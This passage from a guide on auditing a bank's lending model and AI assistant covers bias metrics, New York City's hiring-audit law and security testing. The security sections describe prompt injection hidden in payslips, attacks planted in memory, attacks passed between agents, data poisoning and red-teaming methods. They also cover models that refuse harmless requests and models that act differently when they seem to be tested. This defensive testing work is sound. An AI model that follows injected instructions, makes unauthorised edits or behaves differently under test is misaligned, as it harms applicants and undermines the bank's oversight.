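All three intervals lie below 1, so even the smallest sample is evidence that the approval rates differ, but only the largest sample shows that the ratio is below four-fifths. With 1,000 applicants per group, the auditor should report the ratio with its interval and not call the result a clear failure or a pass. The uncertainty is greater for combinations of characteristics, because 1,000 older applicants might include only 100 older women from a given ethnic group.

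This interval leaves out the uncertainty from applicants who do not state their group. Gerchick and colleagues estimate how large that uncertainty could be by assigning all of these applicants to one group. Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their group. If they all belonged to group B and the model refused them all, the group's approval rate would be 450 / 1,200 = 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If the model approved them all, the ratio would be 0.90. Such extremes are unlikely, but an auditor can use them to check whether the missing data could change the conclusion.

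### The unknown outcomes of refused applicants

A real bank would not have all the numbers in this example. It would know that 540 of the 600 borrowers in group A and 405 of the 450 in group B repaid, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid. In the example, there are 60 such people in group A and 45 in group B. If there were 200 in group B, the bank's records would look the same, but the group's true-positive rate would be 405 / 605, or 67%, instead of 90%.

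Based on the records alone, the true-positive rate for group B could be anywhere from 42%, if all 550 refused members would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. A supplier who reports equal true-positive rates for a lending model has therefore either calculated them only for people who got loans or made an assumption about how many of the others would have repaid, and an auditor should ask which.

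The bank could obtain the missing outcomes by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, but this would cause the harm to borrowers discussed earlier. It could also check whether refused applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders, although those who found another lender may be safer borrowers than the rest.

A more limited check uses only the bank's own borrowers, comparing repayment rates just above the cut-off in each group. If 80% of these borrowers in group A repay but 90% in group B do, the model underestimates group B near the cut-off, and the bank is probably refusing members of group B who are safer than some people it approves in group A. This check assumes the bank offers both groups similar loans, since a smaller loan is easier to repay.

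### Choosing a bias test for a black-box audit

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees a model's inputs and outputs but not how the model works. The choice of test then depends on the auditor's access, the effort each test takes and whether anyone knows the right answers.

| Test | Access needed | Known right answers needed? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare approval rates | Past decisions and applicants' groups | No | Low once the data exist |
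| Compare true-positive rates or calibration | Past decisions or scores, applicants' groups and repayment outcomes | Yes | Low once the outcomes are known |
| Change one characteristic in an application | A way to run new applications through the model | No | Medium, or high if related fields must change too |
| Compare with another model or with expert decisions | Both sets of decisions on the same applications | No, but the comparison must be trustworthy | High if no second model exists |
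| Search for pairs that the model treats unequally | Many queries, with each one depending on the last result | No | High |

An auditor without direct access can give the bank a file of applications and ask its staff to return the scores. This method protects the bank's trade secrets, but the auditor can't confirm that staff used the same model that the bank uses in practice. The method is also impractical for a search, which may take thousands of queries. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) proposes that regulators run a small random share of audited systems alongside the developers and auditors, to deter organisations from supplying false data.

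A consumer group might get no cooperation from the bank. It could ask volunteers to share their applications and the bank's decisions, but people who feel mistreated are more likely to respond, so the group couldn't use the responses to estimate approval rates. Sending the bank invented applications would avoid that problem but might be illegal.

Changing one characteristic shows whether the model uses it directly. A bank can take 500 applications, change the applicant's sex and count how many decisions change. If sex isn't an input, no decisions will change, and the model passes even if it penalises career breaks, which more women have. The tester could change the career history as well, but would then have to decide which differences between applicants result from their sex, and reasonable people may disagree about income or occupation.

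Comparing the model with another lender's can miss a bias that both models share, which they may have if they learned from similar loan records. A search for unequal pairs can find striking cases, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the tester was looking for the worst.

For R2, the bank should first compare approval rates between groups, which doesn't require repayment outcomes. If there is a gap, the bank should investigate it by changing characteristics in applications and checking whether the decisions change. Even if neither test finds a problem, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the groups, applications and characteristics tested.

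### Bias tests for language models

The assistant does not approve loans, but it could discourage some people from applying. In a paired-prompt test, the tester sends the same question twice, changing only a detail that suggests the person's group, such as a name. For example, the question might be whether someone who missed a payment last year can still apply. The tester then checks whether each answer encourages the person to apply.

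Answers can vary by chance, so a difference within one pair proves little. Suppose the tester sends 500 pairs. In 70 pairs, the assistant encourages only the person with a name common in group A, and in 30 it encourages only the person with a name common in group B. Random variation alone should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions. The difference of 40 pairs is 8% of the total, with an approximate 95% interval of 4% to 12%, so the assistant probably favours group A's names. The tester should use many names, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

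A question-answering test asks the model about a short passage. For example, the passage might say that a pensioner and a student both asked about a loan, and the tester might ask which of them had missed payments. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, so a model that regularly picks the student is relying on a stereotype. In a second version, the passage says that the pensioner missed the payments, and the tester checks whether the model still blames the student. This version is needed because a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the first. The well-known BBQ benchmark includes both versions.

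Question-answering tests are easy to score, but they differ from how the bank uses the model. The assistant writes long answers, follows the bank's instructions and reads documents, and is rarely asked to guess which of two strangers missed a payment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have found in their audits that a deployed system behaves differently under live queries than in a benchmark run through a programming interface. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about how the assistant will treat applicants.

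Paired prompts can come closer to real use if the tester sends them to the complete assistant and copies the wording of real questions, but they still cover only the situations the tester chose. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), prominent audits of decisions by language models examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. The paper samples everyday activities, where stereotyping can also do harm. The bank should test routine questions about opening hours or forms as well as questions about credit.

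Before buying a language model, the bank can check whether the benchmark is useful for comparing models by running it and the paired prompts on each model and seeing whether both rank the models in the same order. With three models, the rankings would match by chance one time in six, so a match would be only weak evidence that the benchmark is useful. If the rankings differ, the bank should rely on the paired prompts, because they are closer to how it will use the model.

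### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City has written one fairness metric into law. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The law does not cover loans, but it could apply if the bank used such a tool to hire staff in the city.

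The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets the metric, an "impact ratio" for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. For tools that select candidates, this is the selection-rate ratio defined above. For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all candidates. The rule sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity.

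The median can hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, all of them could be men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) make this general objection in *Local Law 144*. They also criticise an earlier draft of the metric, which compared average scores, because neither version captures differences across the whole range of scores.

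Small groups are also hard to test. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool screens 2,571 candidates in 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. Only the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to remove this exemption because it can exclude the people most vulnerable to bias. A ratio based on 17 people is unreliable, but combining several years of data would be better than leaving the group out.

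The impact ratio is practical because auditors can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. But equal ratios do not prove that a tool judges qualifications fairly, and a tool's ratings do not show who got the job. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process.

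Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some candidates was missing. When the researchers assigned all the candidates with missing data to one group at a time, as in the calculation above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these candidates had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

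The rule allows test data if an employer has too few real cases, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats people. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires, so even a simple metric needs checking.

The city did little of this checking itself. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most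 of the recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among its early priorities under a new commissioner.

The number of published audits is a poor measure of compliance because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that its tool is exempt.

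The federal basis of the four-fifths rule is also in doubt. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind parts of them. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York's rule defines the impact ratio in its own text, so employers there would still have to calculate it. Auditors who use 0.8 as a threshold, including the bank's, should record their own reasons for choosing it.

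## Tests for attack, data leakage and misuse

Attackers search for the input that does the most damage and try again after each failure. Two of the bank's risks, disclosure of personal data (R4) and hostile instructions to the assistant (R5), can involve attackers, so the tester has to act like one.

A low failure rate gives less assurance when people are deliberately looking for failures. If the assistant gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000, few ordinary applicants will see it. But someone who has found that question can ask it again and tell others about it.

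### The attacker's goal, access and effort

An attack that works once in 100 attempts will usually succeed for someone who tries 300 times. Real attackers would probably need fewer attempts, because a failed one often gives a hint about what to change. A report that the assistant "resisted attack" therefore means little unless the tester states who was attacking.

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open community for software security, gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester thinks the model is very unlikely to be stolen, so he or she searches for harmful altered photos using only the model's outputs. The search finds a few that fool the model, but most are photos an attacker could not feasibly produce, and the others cause harmless errors. However, the risk analysis assumes an experienced machine-learning expert with several days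 available, who could train a similar model on an existing database of horse photos. The tester therefore trains such a model, looks for weaknesses in it, and tries the resulting photos on the real one. One photo would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails. It would have passed if the risk analysis had assumed an amateur with only an afternoon available.

The map therefore needs three more fields for these tests. The goal determines what counts as success, access determines what the tester may see and use, and effort determines when the tester may stop. The entries below are illustrative.

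| Mechanism | Goal | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5: Instructions hidden in a document | A dishonest loan broker wants to raise clients' stated incomes | Prepares clients' documents; cannot see the assistant's instructions | Two weeks and 200 uploads |
| R4: Disclosure in conversation | A stranger wants to know one applicant's income | The public website, without the applicant's login | An afternoon and 100 questions |
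| R4: Recall of training data | A criminal wants any customer's details | Direct queries to the language model | A month and a million queries |

Each assumption can become outdated separately. If the supplier published the language model for anyone to download, the third attacker would gain much more access. If someone released a free tool that did two weeks' work in an hour, the effort limits would be too low.

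OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so an attack is likely wherever attackers can type into the system directly. The likelihood of an attack through instructions hidden in a document depends on whether an attacker can get the document into the system unnoticed.

A clean result does not measure this likelihood. If none of 200 payslips with hidden instructions changes an application, the usual calculation suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.5% of such payslips would succeed. The calculation is valid only if the 200 payslips are a random sample of those attackers will use, but attackers choose their own and may do so after seeing which ones fail.

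### Altered inputs and poisoned data

The table matches six kinds of risk to tests.

| Risk | Test | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an input to get a wrong decision | Search for alterations that an attacker could really make | Harmful alterations found within the effort limit |
| Someone corrupts the training data | Trace records to their source; compare models trained with and without suspicious records | Unexplained records and changed decisions |
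| The system reveals personal data | Leakage probes with invented or known details | Details revealed |
| Someone gives an assistant hostile instructions | Prompt-injection test | Unauthorised actions and disclosures |
| Someone asks a model for help with something harmful | Refusal test | Harmful answers, and refusals of harmless requests |
| A model could help someone cause a catastrophe | Expert evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Tasks completed, compared with people who lack the model |

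The bank's six example risks do not include altered applications or corrupted training data, so these belong among the other fourteen on its register.

People who want a loan they can't repay may alter their applications to mislead the scoring model. They can misstate a job title or the purpose of the loan, but they can't easily change their credit history. The tester should list the fields an applicant could falsify without the bank noticing, then change only those. Image tests often limit how far an altered picture may differ from the original, but a limit on the total change makes less sense for loan applications, because one false job title can matter more than ten small changes to amounts.

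Suppose the tester does this for 500 refused applications and gets 60 of them approved, mostly by changing the job title. The bank could then verify job titles or remove the field from the model. The tester should leave out truthful changes, such as a request for a smaller loan, because the bank wants applicants to make them.

The search is easiest for a tester who can see the model's internal parameters. OWASP recommends using that access only if an attacker could obtain the parameters too. Otherwise, the tester works from the model's outputs, then from a copy, and then from informed guesses, stopping as soon as they find a feasible and harmful input. The bank could still give its tester full access, since finding no such input would then be stronger evidence that the model is secure. But if the tester did find one with full access, that would not prove that an applicant could find the same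 weakness.

OWASP's test also covers the system around the model. The bank's tester would check whether the website detects someone submitting 50 versions of one application, and whether an outsider could collect enough decisions to train a useful copy of the model.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, or of the model itself, to change how the model behaves. OWASP suggests looking for it with ordinary performance tests that check whether the model still meets its acceptance criteria. These tests can reveal broad damage, but they can miss a targeted attack. Suppose someone adds 50 false loans to 100,000 records so that the model approves anyone who names a certain employer. Accuracy on held-out loans would hardly change, because few or none of those borrowers name that employer.

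The bank therefore also has to check where its records came from and who could edit them. If a batch looks suspicious, the bank can train the model with and without it and compare decisions on similar applications. It can't do this for the supplier's language model, so it has to ask what the supplier checked.

### Leaks of personal data

To test for disclosure in conversation (R4), the tester uses another account to try to obtain an invented applicant's details, and a program searches the answers for those details. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for someone's phone number and the program looks for any series of digits. At the bank, this would also flag the customer hotline number, so searching for the invented applicant's number is more precise. Searching for exact details would still miss an income given as "a little over four thousand a month", so someone should also read a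 sample of the conversations.

The three probes that Eticas uses for such disclosures can give very different results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite published figures in which an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in none of the trials without examples, but in 84% of those with three examples. A bank that tested this model only without examples would have missed the leak.

Testing for recall of training data requires a comparison group. Suppose the tester enters the beginnings of 1,000 past conversations that the supplier used for training, and the model completes the applicant's income correctly in 40. Many incomes are round numbers, so the model may have guessed some of these. The tester should repeat the test with 1,000 similar conversations that the supplier did not use. If the model gets 35 of those right, the first result is weak evidence of recall. If it gets two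 right, the model has almost certainly memorised some incomes.

Many assistants also search a collection of documents and pass the relevant passages to the language model. OWASP recommends testing the search component separately, by querying it with different users' credentials. If the bank's assistant searches applicants' files, the search component fails this test when it returns a file the user is not allowed to see. It fails even if the language model then declines to use the file, because the search has already passed on data it should have withheld. The tester should also delete a document and check that the search no longer finds it, including in any temporary copies.

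These checks would help the bank test for leaks between customers, one of the untested mechanisms on its map. They cover only the bank's own document collection, not the conversations that the supplier stores.

### Hostile instructions

A language model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as text in the same input, so it can process part of a payslip as an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. It is direct if the attacker types the instruction and indirect if the instruction arrives in a document, web page or other text the assistant reads.

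OWASP suggests starting from a collection of known attacks, removing those whose success would be acceptable, and adapting the rest to the system. For the bank, an attack that makes the assistant tell a rude joke matters less than one that changes the income on an application. The tester then pairs each attack with a way to detect whether it succeeded. At the bank, the tester compares each application before and after the attack, which also reveals edits that the assistant does not mention.

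Test attacks have to take the same route as real ones, so the tester uploads the payslips through the bank's website, with the same filters, model version, instructions and permissions that applicants will encounter. The tester repeats the test because the results can vary.

The tester also rewords and reformats the attacks to see whether they get past the filters. This mainly measures how much effort an attacker needs. OWASP gives the result little weight in estimating risk, because tools that produce such variations are widely available. A filter that stops only the original wording may discourage people who are playing around, but it does not protect against a broker who earns money from each approved loan.

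Under OWASP's approach, the bank could accept a successful attack if an alert lets staff reverse the damage in time. The bank's threshold is stricter, since any changed application blocks the release. The stricter threshold is sensible if the bank decides on loans faster than staff respond to alerts.

A system that rejected every document would pass all these tests, so the tester also needs to include harmless documents. If the filter blocks 30 of 1,000 ordinary payslips and the bank receives 60 applications a day with one payslip each, about two honest applicants a day will have trouble applying.

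### Harmful requests

In a refusal test, the tester asks a model for help with something harmful and counts how often it refuses. The bank might ask its assistant how to forge a payslip. The bank should pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as which payslips it accepts. If the assistant refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests and 24 of 200 harmless ones, the refusal rates are 98% and 12%. The refusals of harmless requests may be the bigger problem for applicants.

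A program can't always recognise a harmful answer by its wording, so a person or another model has to judge it. An answer may apologise and then explain everything, or agree to help and contain nothing useful. The judge should also consider how easily the user could find the same information elsewhere, which OWASP considers when assessing severity.

### Capability and propensity

A refusal test measures a model's *propensity*, which is what it tends to do under given conditions. It does not measure *capability*, which is what the model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. A model that refuses 98% of requests to forge a payslip may still be able to forge one, while a model that always agrees may produce unconvincing forgeries.

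Capability and propensity need separate tests because neither result can be calculated from the other. To test whether the bank's assistant can edit a stranger's application, the tester orders it to do so, gives it hints and several attempts, and reports the best result. To measure how often it makes unwanted edits, the tester runs 5,000 ordinary conversations in which nobody asks for an edit and counts the edits. If the assistant succeeds in the first test and makes two edits in the second, it has the capability and a propensity of 0.04% under those conditions.

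An assistant's propensity to cause harm matters most when assessing the risk of accidents, provided it is capable of causing that harm. Its capability is a safer guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers will try to overcome its reluctance.

A capability test can underestimate a model if the tester lacks skill or the model refuses the task. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing more attempts, providing suitable tools and, if the supplier agrees, using a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. A propensity test can mislead if its conditions differ from real use. The model may also behave differently because an input looks like a test, so the bank should base its test conversations on real ones.

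Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Only specialists can reliably tell a workable answer from one that merely sounds plausible, and they often test models on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Because people can also learn from books and websites, the evaluation needs a comparison group that works without the model.

Suppose 12 of 40 people complete such a task with the model and 10 of 40 complete it with only a search engine. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −15 to 25. This result shows no clear benefit from the model, but the study is too small to rule out a large one.

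The bank doesn't have the specialists for this work, so it should rely on the supplier's evaluation, after checking that the evaluation covers the version of the model the bank uses. But the bank should run its own refusal tests, since its instructions to the assistant can change what the model tends to do.

### Fixed attacks, automated search and human red teaming

Testers can obtain attacks in three ways. They can run a fixed attack set unchanged on each version of a system. They can use an automated search, in which a program creates attacks and uses the results to adjust its next attempts. They can also use human red teaming, in which people look for failures using their own judgement.

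| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Low once the set exists | High, apart from variation in the system's answers | The system resisted these attacks |
| Automated search | Moderate, mainly computing time and setup | Medium, since each search may take a different path | This search method found nothing within its budget |
| Human red teaming | High, since every round takes specialists' time | Low, since another team would try other things | This team found nothing with its skills, access and time |

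A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions, but developers may protect the system against only those attacks. The bank can detect this by keeping some attacks secret from its developers. The set also becomes outdated as new attacks appear, and OWASP warns that even automated tools mostly use published methods.

An automated search works well when a program can recognise success, such as a change to an application. It is less suitable when success requires judgement, for instance about whether an answer misleads an elderly applicant. People can make these judgements and think of attack routes outside the software, like persuading a branch employee to upload a document. When the bank's red team finds a successful attack, the testers can use a program to generate variations and add the best ones to the fixed set.

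Success rates from these methods are hard to compare because testers count successes differently. Suppose a tester has 50 goals, such as changing an income or obtaining an address, and makes 20 attempts at each. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 3%. But if those 30 successes cover 15 different goals, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at each goal achieves 30% of them. An auditor should ask for both figures and for the number of attempts per goal.

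ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification on red teaming, TS 42119-7. According to its scope, it will define terms and give guidance on identifying risks and possible attacks, planning and carrying out assessments, reporting findings, and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. It will apply to all types of AI systems and will not be tied to any technology, so the bank will probably still have to look elsewhere for attacks specific to its assistant.

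ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 was still unfinished in August 2026. The project dates from 15 April 2025, and Germany's standards body still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage of drafting. Readers can easily miss this because ISO/IEC describe the specification in the present tense in the introduction to TS 42119-2. A supplier who claimed at that time to have followed TS 42119-7 could only have followed a draft, so an auditor should ask to see the procedure the supplier actually used.

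### What agents add

The bank's assistant is a simple agent because it can act on an application as well as answer questions. What an agent can do depends on its permissions, tools and memory, and on the other agents it communicates with. A test of the language model alone does not cover these.

To test permissions, the tester bypasses the language model and sends the server a request to edit someone else's application. If the server accepts it, the only protection is an instruction to the assistant not to make such edits, and OWASP does not count an instruction as an enforced control against prompt injection. The tester should first confirm that the control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, a failure could mean that the attack defeated the control or that the control never worked.

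Tool calls that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The assistant may need to read an applicant's file and to send emails, but it should not email the file to a stranger. The tester therefore has to examine the whole sequence of calls. A sequence can also fail halfway without any attack. If the assistant deletes an old income figure and the connection breaks before it enters the new one, the application will be wrong.

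If an assistant has memory, an attack can take effect days after it is planted. Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction on Monday, and the assistant saves the instruction in its notes. On Thursday, the applicant asks for a change of address, and the assistant reads its notes and changes the income too. A tester who checked the application on Monday would have found nothing wrong. OWASP warns that even within one conversation, a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth, so single questions and long conversations need separate tests.

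Agents can also pass attacks to one another. The bank's assistant might reject instructions from applicants but trust a report from another agent that checks documents. If that agent copies a hidden instruction into its report, the assistant may follow it, even though each agent passed its own test. People are part of these chains too, and OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or a long series of requests leads human reviewers to approve actions they would normally reject. For the bank, this is close to R6, the risk that loan officers rely on the score without checking it.

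A test of the whole system shows whether an attack causes harm, and tests of its parts show why. Suppose the tester uploads the 200 payslips and no application changes. The records show that the filter stopped 150 payslips, and that the language model did not follow the instructions in 30 and attempted an edit for the other 20. The server rejected those 20 edits because the applicant had not confirmed them. The system passes, but it depends on the confirmation step. If the bank removed that step to make the website more convenient, one in ten of these payslips could change an application.

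MITRE (2026) looked for such critical points in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. It matched attack patterns to its own catalogue of techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and identified the techniques that attackers depend on. Such investigations can help a bank decide which parts to test most thoroughly, but they do not measure how often an attack would succeed against the bank's own assistant.

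### How security taxonomies link threats to tests

Planners can use published lists of threats to check whether they have overlooked an attack. In August, OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on language models. According to SC Media, prompt injection comes first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means that a system can do more than it should, such as editing applications without confirmation. The bank's R4 and R5 therefore correspond to the top of the list.

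According to a security executive quoted by OWASP (2026), the 2026 edition of the ranking is the first to combine expert opinion with data from thousands of incidents. But the ranking reflects many kinds of applications, so it can't replace the bank's own. Incident data may also underrepresent attacks that victims do not notice or report.

The Top 10 includes attack scenarios and countermeasures, and links its entries to other frameworks. For test procedures, a planner can use the AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) published in November. The guide groups repeatable test cases by whether they apply to the application, model, infrastructure or data. Several share their names with threats, including separate tests for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, which makes it easy to find a test for a given threat. But the guide draws on the 2025 edition of the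 Top 10, so a planner who starts from the 2026 list should match entries by definition, not rank.

OWASP also lists which threats various testing tools cover. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, covers altered inputs and some attempts to extract training data, but not prompt injection. It works with tables of data as well as images and text, so the bank could use it for the scoring model but would need another tool for the assistant. A tick in such a list shows that the tool addresses the threat, but not how thoroughly.

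MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue used in the OpenClaw investigation, describes attackers' techniques in more detail and links them to countermeasures and real cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project begun in 2024 helped add or update more than 45 techniques, 20 case studies and 10 countermeasures, with much of the work on agents and language models. Users can now filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

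ATLAS has only begun to add tests. The project produced guidance and code for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and in May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the code. For most techniques, the bank's testers still have to design the probe and set the threshold. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the map should record which release the bank used.

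## Checking what the map misses and whether each test fits its risk

The bank's map can mislead a reader if a mechanism has no test, or if its test measures something else. The bank can find missing tests by counting, but it has to examine each link between a test and a risk to find the unsuitable ones.

### Three ways to calculate coverage

Coverage is the share of risks or mechanisms with at least one linked test. The bank counts only tests it has run, and the same tests give three different coverage figures.

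| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | R1 to R5 have at least one completed test; R6 has none | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Mechanisms | The bank has tested seven of the twelve | 7 of 12, or 58% |
| Exposure | The risk scores of R1 to R5 add up to 31 of the 35 points | 31 of 35, or 89% |

The first figure counts disclosure of personal data (R4) as covered, although nobody has tested for leaks between customers. The exposure figure has the same flaw and also depends on how the bank numbers its rating levels. If the bank numbered the consequence levels 1, 2 and 5, coverage would rise to 45 of 49 points, or 92%, without any new tests. The bank could instead divide each risk's score equally among its mechanisms, which gives 24 of 35 points, or 69%, but it has no evidence that a risk's mechanisms contribute equally.

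A report should give the mechanism figure, because tests probe mechanisms. It should also list the gaps, since coverage would be 58% whether the five untested mechanisms were trivial or serious. The bank has not tested for wrong labels in the loan records, disadvantage from combined characteristics, leaks between customers, officers following wrong scores, or officers no longer checking applications.

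Even the mechanism figure is easy to manipulate. If the bank split "someone types the instructions" into four mechanisms, one for each language it had tested, coverage would rise to 10 of 15, or 67%. If it dropped R6 because the risk concerns people, coverage would be 7 of 10, or 70%. An auditor should therefore compare the list with earlier versions and ask the bank to explain each change. The auditor should also compare the list with a published taxonomy, because the calculation omits any mechanism that nobody thought of.

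Coverage does not measure results, so the bank could have failed all seven tests and still have the same figures. Those figures also include only the six example risks, and a report on the whole register would have to count all twenty.

### What public benchmarks cover

The bank might try to fill some gaps with its language-model supplier's published benchmark results. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such benchmarks cover the risks of general-purpose models. It drew five benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers, choosing ones that at least some of them used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

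A language model then sorted each question by what it tests, using the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A question could receive several labels. Experts labeled 597 of the questions to check the sorting. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions were about hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. No questions were about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, or the propensities for collusion and conflict with other AI systems. Only 31 questions were about offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

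Some of the large counts are also misleading. More than 80% of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the method treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Another 9,502 questions supposedly tested whether a model can process several media, such as images and sound, but most contained only text.

The study by Prandi and colleagues shows that a developer who reported only these six benchmarks would provide no evidence about the three missing capabilities. The researchers conclude from the zeros that there is no standardised method to detect those capabilities, but their data cannot show this. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions and BBQ, the bias benchmark, another 30%, and neither was designed to test whether a model evades oversight. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and the SecureBio tests, which their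 own table lists as in use at two developers. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside organisations.

Tests for some of these capabilities now exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) groups 19 public benchmarks under the four main risks in the EU code, including loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on how far its latest models speed up its own AI research, and outside testing by the research organisation METR supported its assessment. But a broad heading such as loss of control can have many tests but none for self-replication, so an auditor should look for evidence on each capability separately.

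Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024, before building their own benchmark, AIR-Bench. They matched three safety benchmarks to the 45 categories at the third level of their taxonomy. The benchmarks covered 12, 23 and 32 categories, and 21 of the 45 categories had at most one benchmark. All three missed automated decision-making, which includes decisions about creditworthiness. These figures are now out of date, and AIR-Bench added prompts on creditworthiness. But models score well on those prompts by refusing to decide, so the prompts cover the category without showing whether a lender's decisions are fair.

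### Construct validity

That mismatch is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". An auditor should therefore start by comparing the benchmark's definition with the harm on the map.

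Researchers can also compare how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same property should produce more similar rankings than tests of different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently. This does not prove that any of them is faulty, because one label may cover several distinct problems. But a bank can't assume that it would reach the same conclusion from two different bias benchmarks.

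Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. When a passage does not contain the answer, a model may pick one of the people because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same error. A supplier's new model may therefore score higher only because it reasons better. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. BBQ has a separate bias score, so an auditor should ask for both.

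Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, looks closer to a lending decision. A model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, sex, race and education, and it scores worse the more its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual income inequality may therefore score worse. This could explain why the rankings tracked general knowledge more closely than bias.

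The scoring method also affected the rankings. Two benchmarks that both used a language model as the judge tended to rank models more alike than two benchmarks that were meant to measure the same concept. If one language model judges all of the bank's tests of its assistant, the results may agree partly because they share a judge.

The bank can check its own tests by planting a fault and seeing whether the test finds it. For R2, a tester could lower the scores of all applicants over 60 by a known amount and see whether the comparison of approval rates shows the gap. For the hidden-instruction test (R5), the tester could switch off the other safeguards and replace the language model with a simple program that follows every instruction it reads. If the 200 payslips still change no applications, the test is broken, and the bank should mark that mechanism as untested. Mechanism coverage would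 then fall to 6 of 12, or 50%, while risk coverage would stay at 83%.

### Scores that reflect general ability

Sometimes a safety score rises because a model is more capable in general. To check for this, researchers calculate the rank correlation between models' scores on the safety test and their scores on a test of general ability. It ranges from −1, when the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, to 1, when they rank them in the same order.

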